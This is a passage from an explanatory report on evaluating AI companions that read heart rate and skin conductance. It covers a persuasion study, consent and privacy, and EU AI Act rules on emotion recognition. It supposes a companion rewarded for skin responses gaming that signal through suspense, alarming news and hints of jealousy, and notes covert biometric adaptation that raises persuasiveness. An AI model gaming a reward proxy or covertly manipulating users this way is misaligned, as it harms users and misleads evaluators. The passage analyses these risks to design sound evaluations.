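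*Sensed but Not Told* shows that hidden adaptation can influence users even without a clear difference in their ratings of affect. The chatbot argued against opinions that participants held. In half of the conversations, it received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and choose its tone accordingly. Before participants knew that it had these data, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale in the conversations where it did. Over the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. Ratings of valence and arousal did not clearly differ.

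The result doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The data came with extra instructions, which may have made the chatbot more assertive regardless of the readings. With only 24 people, the size of the effect is also uncertain. Still, an evaluator who measured only affect would have missed a change in how strongly the chatbot influenced people.

Training a companion on the signals would be worse than letting it read them. The agents above used sensor data to choose or shape replies, but their makers didn't train the language models to raise or lower a signal. Suppose a company rewarded its companion for messages that produced large skin responses. Before training, enjoyment and skin response might correlate at .3 across messages, because lively messages raise both. Messages with skin responses two standard deviations above the mean would then average 0.6 standard deviations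 above the mean in enjoyment.

Training the companion could break the correlation between EDA and enjoyment. The companion might learn to use suspense, alarming news and hints of jealousy, which all produce large responses. If it raised EDA by two standard deviations through suspense alone, an evaluator who relied on the old correlation would report a gain in enjoyment of 0.6 standard deviations when the true gain was zero. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target.

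A companion rewarded for lowering users' heart rate could also find shortcuts, such as telling them to sit down, breathe slowly and type less, all of which can change the recording without improving how they feel. In *MEM-STRESS*, the chatbot with ring data recommended body-related coping skills more often than the other chatbot (14.5% against 5.7% of recommendations). Nobody had rewarded it for lowering heart rate, and such skills may help people, but they act partly on the signal an evaluator would use to judge them.

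The evaluator could use a measure that the companion has never received, such as facial muscle activity. Withholding EDA from a companion trained on heart rate would give less protection, because the two signals often change together for reasons unrelated to reported feelings. The evaluator should also test the companion with its sensing turned off. *Sensed but Not Told* recommends that this mode remove the instructions as well as the data, and that developers log what the model received and when. Its preliminary test supports removing both, since judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 15.1% of cases when the chatbot had only the instructions and in 2.8% when it had only the data.

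However, turning off the sensors doesn't undo training. A companion that learned to write suspenseful messages will keep writing them when nobody is wearing a sensor.

### Consent and privacy

The experiment would combine very private records. A chat log may describe a user's marriage or thoughts of suicide, and a heart recording may reveal an irregular rhythm that the user doesn't know about. Matching the two by time would show which sentence came before each bodily response. Even without such matching, one student in the pilot by Dongre and colleagues worried that "someone would see" their chat.

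For the main comparison, the evaluator needs only the time of each message and which version of the companion sent it, so users should be able to agree to the sensors without handing over the full text of their chats. The plan should also say who will tell a participant about a worrying heart recording, what happens if someone mentions self-harm, and when the team will delete the raw data. Partners and flatmates who answer questionnaires need to give their own consent.

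Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because users who know the hypothesis may try to confirm it. The evaluator can tell them at the start that the two versions differ and explain how after the last visit. Hiding the use of bodily data is harder to justify. *Sensed but Not Told* hid it for two conversations on everyday topics, with approval from an ethics committee and a full explanation afterwards. A user discussing a bereavement with a companion is more vulnerable than the participants in that study.

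People who are told about sensing may not understand it. One participant in that study knew the chatbot was using body data but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." A consent form for an adaptive companion should therefore give examples of how a reading could change a reply.

Switching versions may also upset some users, because those who have spent two weeks with a companion that remembers them will lose that feature. Researchers should tell users about the switch from the start and let them leave without losing payment for the time they have given.

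### EU rules on emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. A classifier that labels a user "distressed" from heart rate and EDA would fit that definition. An evaluator who uses ordinary statistics to compare average skin conductance between two versions of a companion is probably not operating such a system, though the boundary is debatable.

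In guidelines dated 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that the Act requires organisations using these systems to inform everyone exposed, including children, no later than the first exposure. The duty applies whether the analysis happens live or afterwards, so it would cover a team that recorded users in March and ran a classifier in June. Informing people does not by itself make the system lawful, and data protection law also applies.

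The guidelines also treat every emotion recognition system as high-risk unless the Act bans it. The EU has postponed the further requirements for high-risk systems, which will apply to this category from 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, still gave that date on 29 November 2026, and reported that the Act's transparency rules, including the duty to inform people, kept their original date of 2 August 2026.

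The EU's ban on AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions has applied since February 2025. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* notes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and explains that detecting a physical state such as tiredness doesn't count as emotion recognition. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* discusses wearables that measure heart rate variability and skin conductance. A study like the one in which Google employees wore stress-detecting watches, or a test of a companion on pupils at school, could therefore raise legal questions in the EU.

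Whether research is exempt is less settled. According to Heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat smartwatch AI as high-risk if it detects feelings from data such as heart rate. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reads the guidelines as giving no research exemption to AI that monitors study participants through biometric signals, because the classification depends on what the system is for and not only on how the study protocol describes it. This is one law firm's interpretation, but a company that tests a companion with an emotion classifier it also plans to sell would be unwise to count on an exemption.

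The experiment with the memory feature doesn't need a classifier, because it compares averages across a few hundred users and measures valence with facial recordings, ratings and choices. Leaving the classifier out would probably avoid the hardest legal questions. The evaluator would lose little, since classifiers have so far been poor at judging valence in people and situations they weren't trained on.
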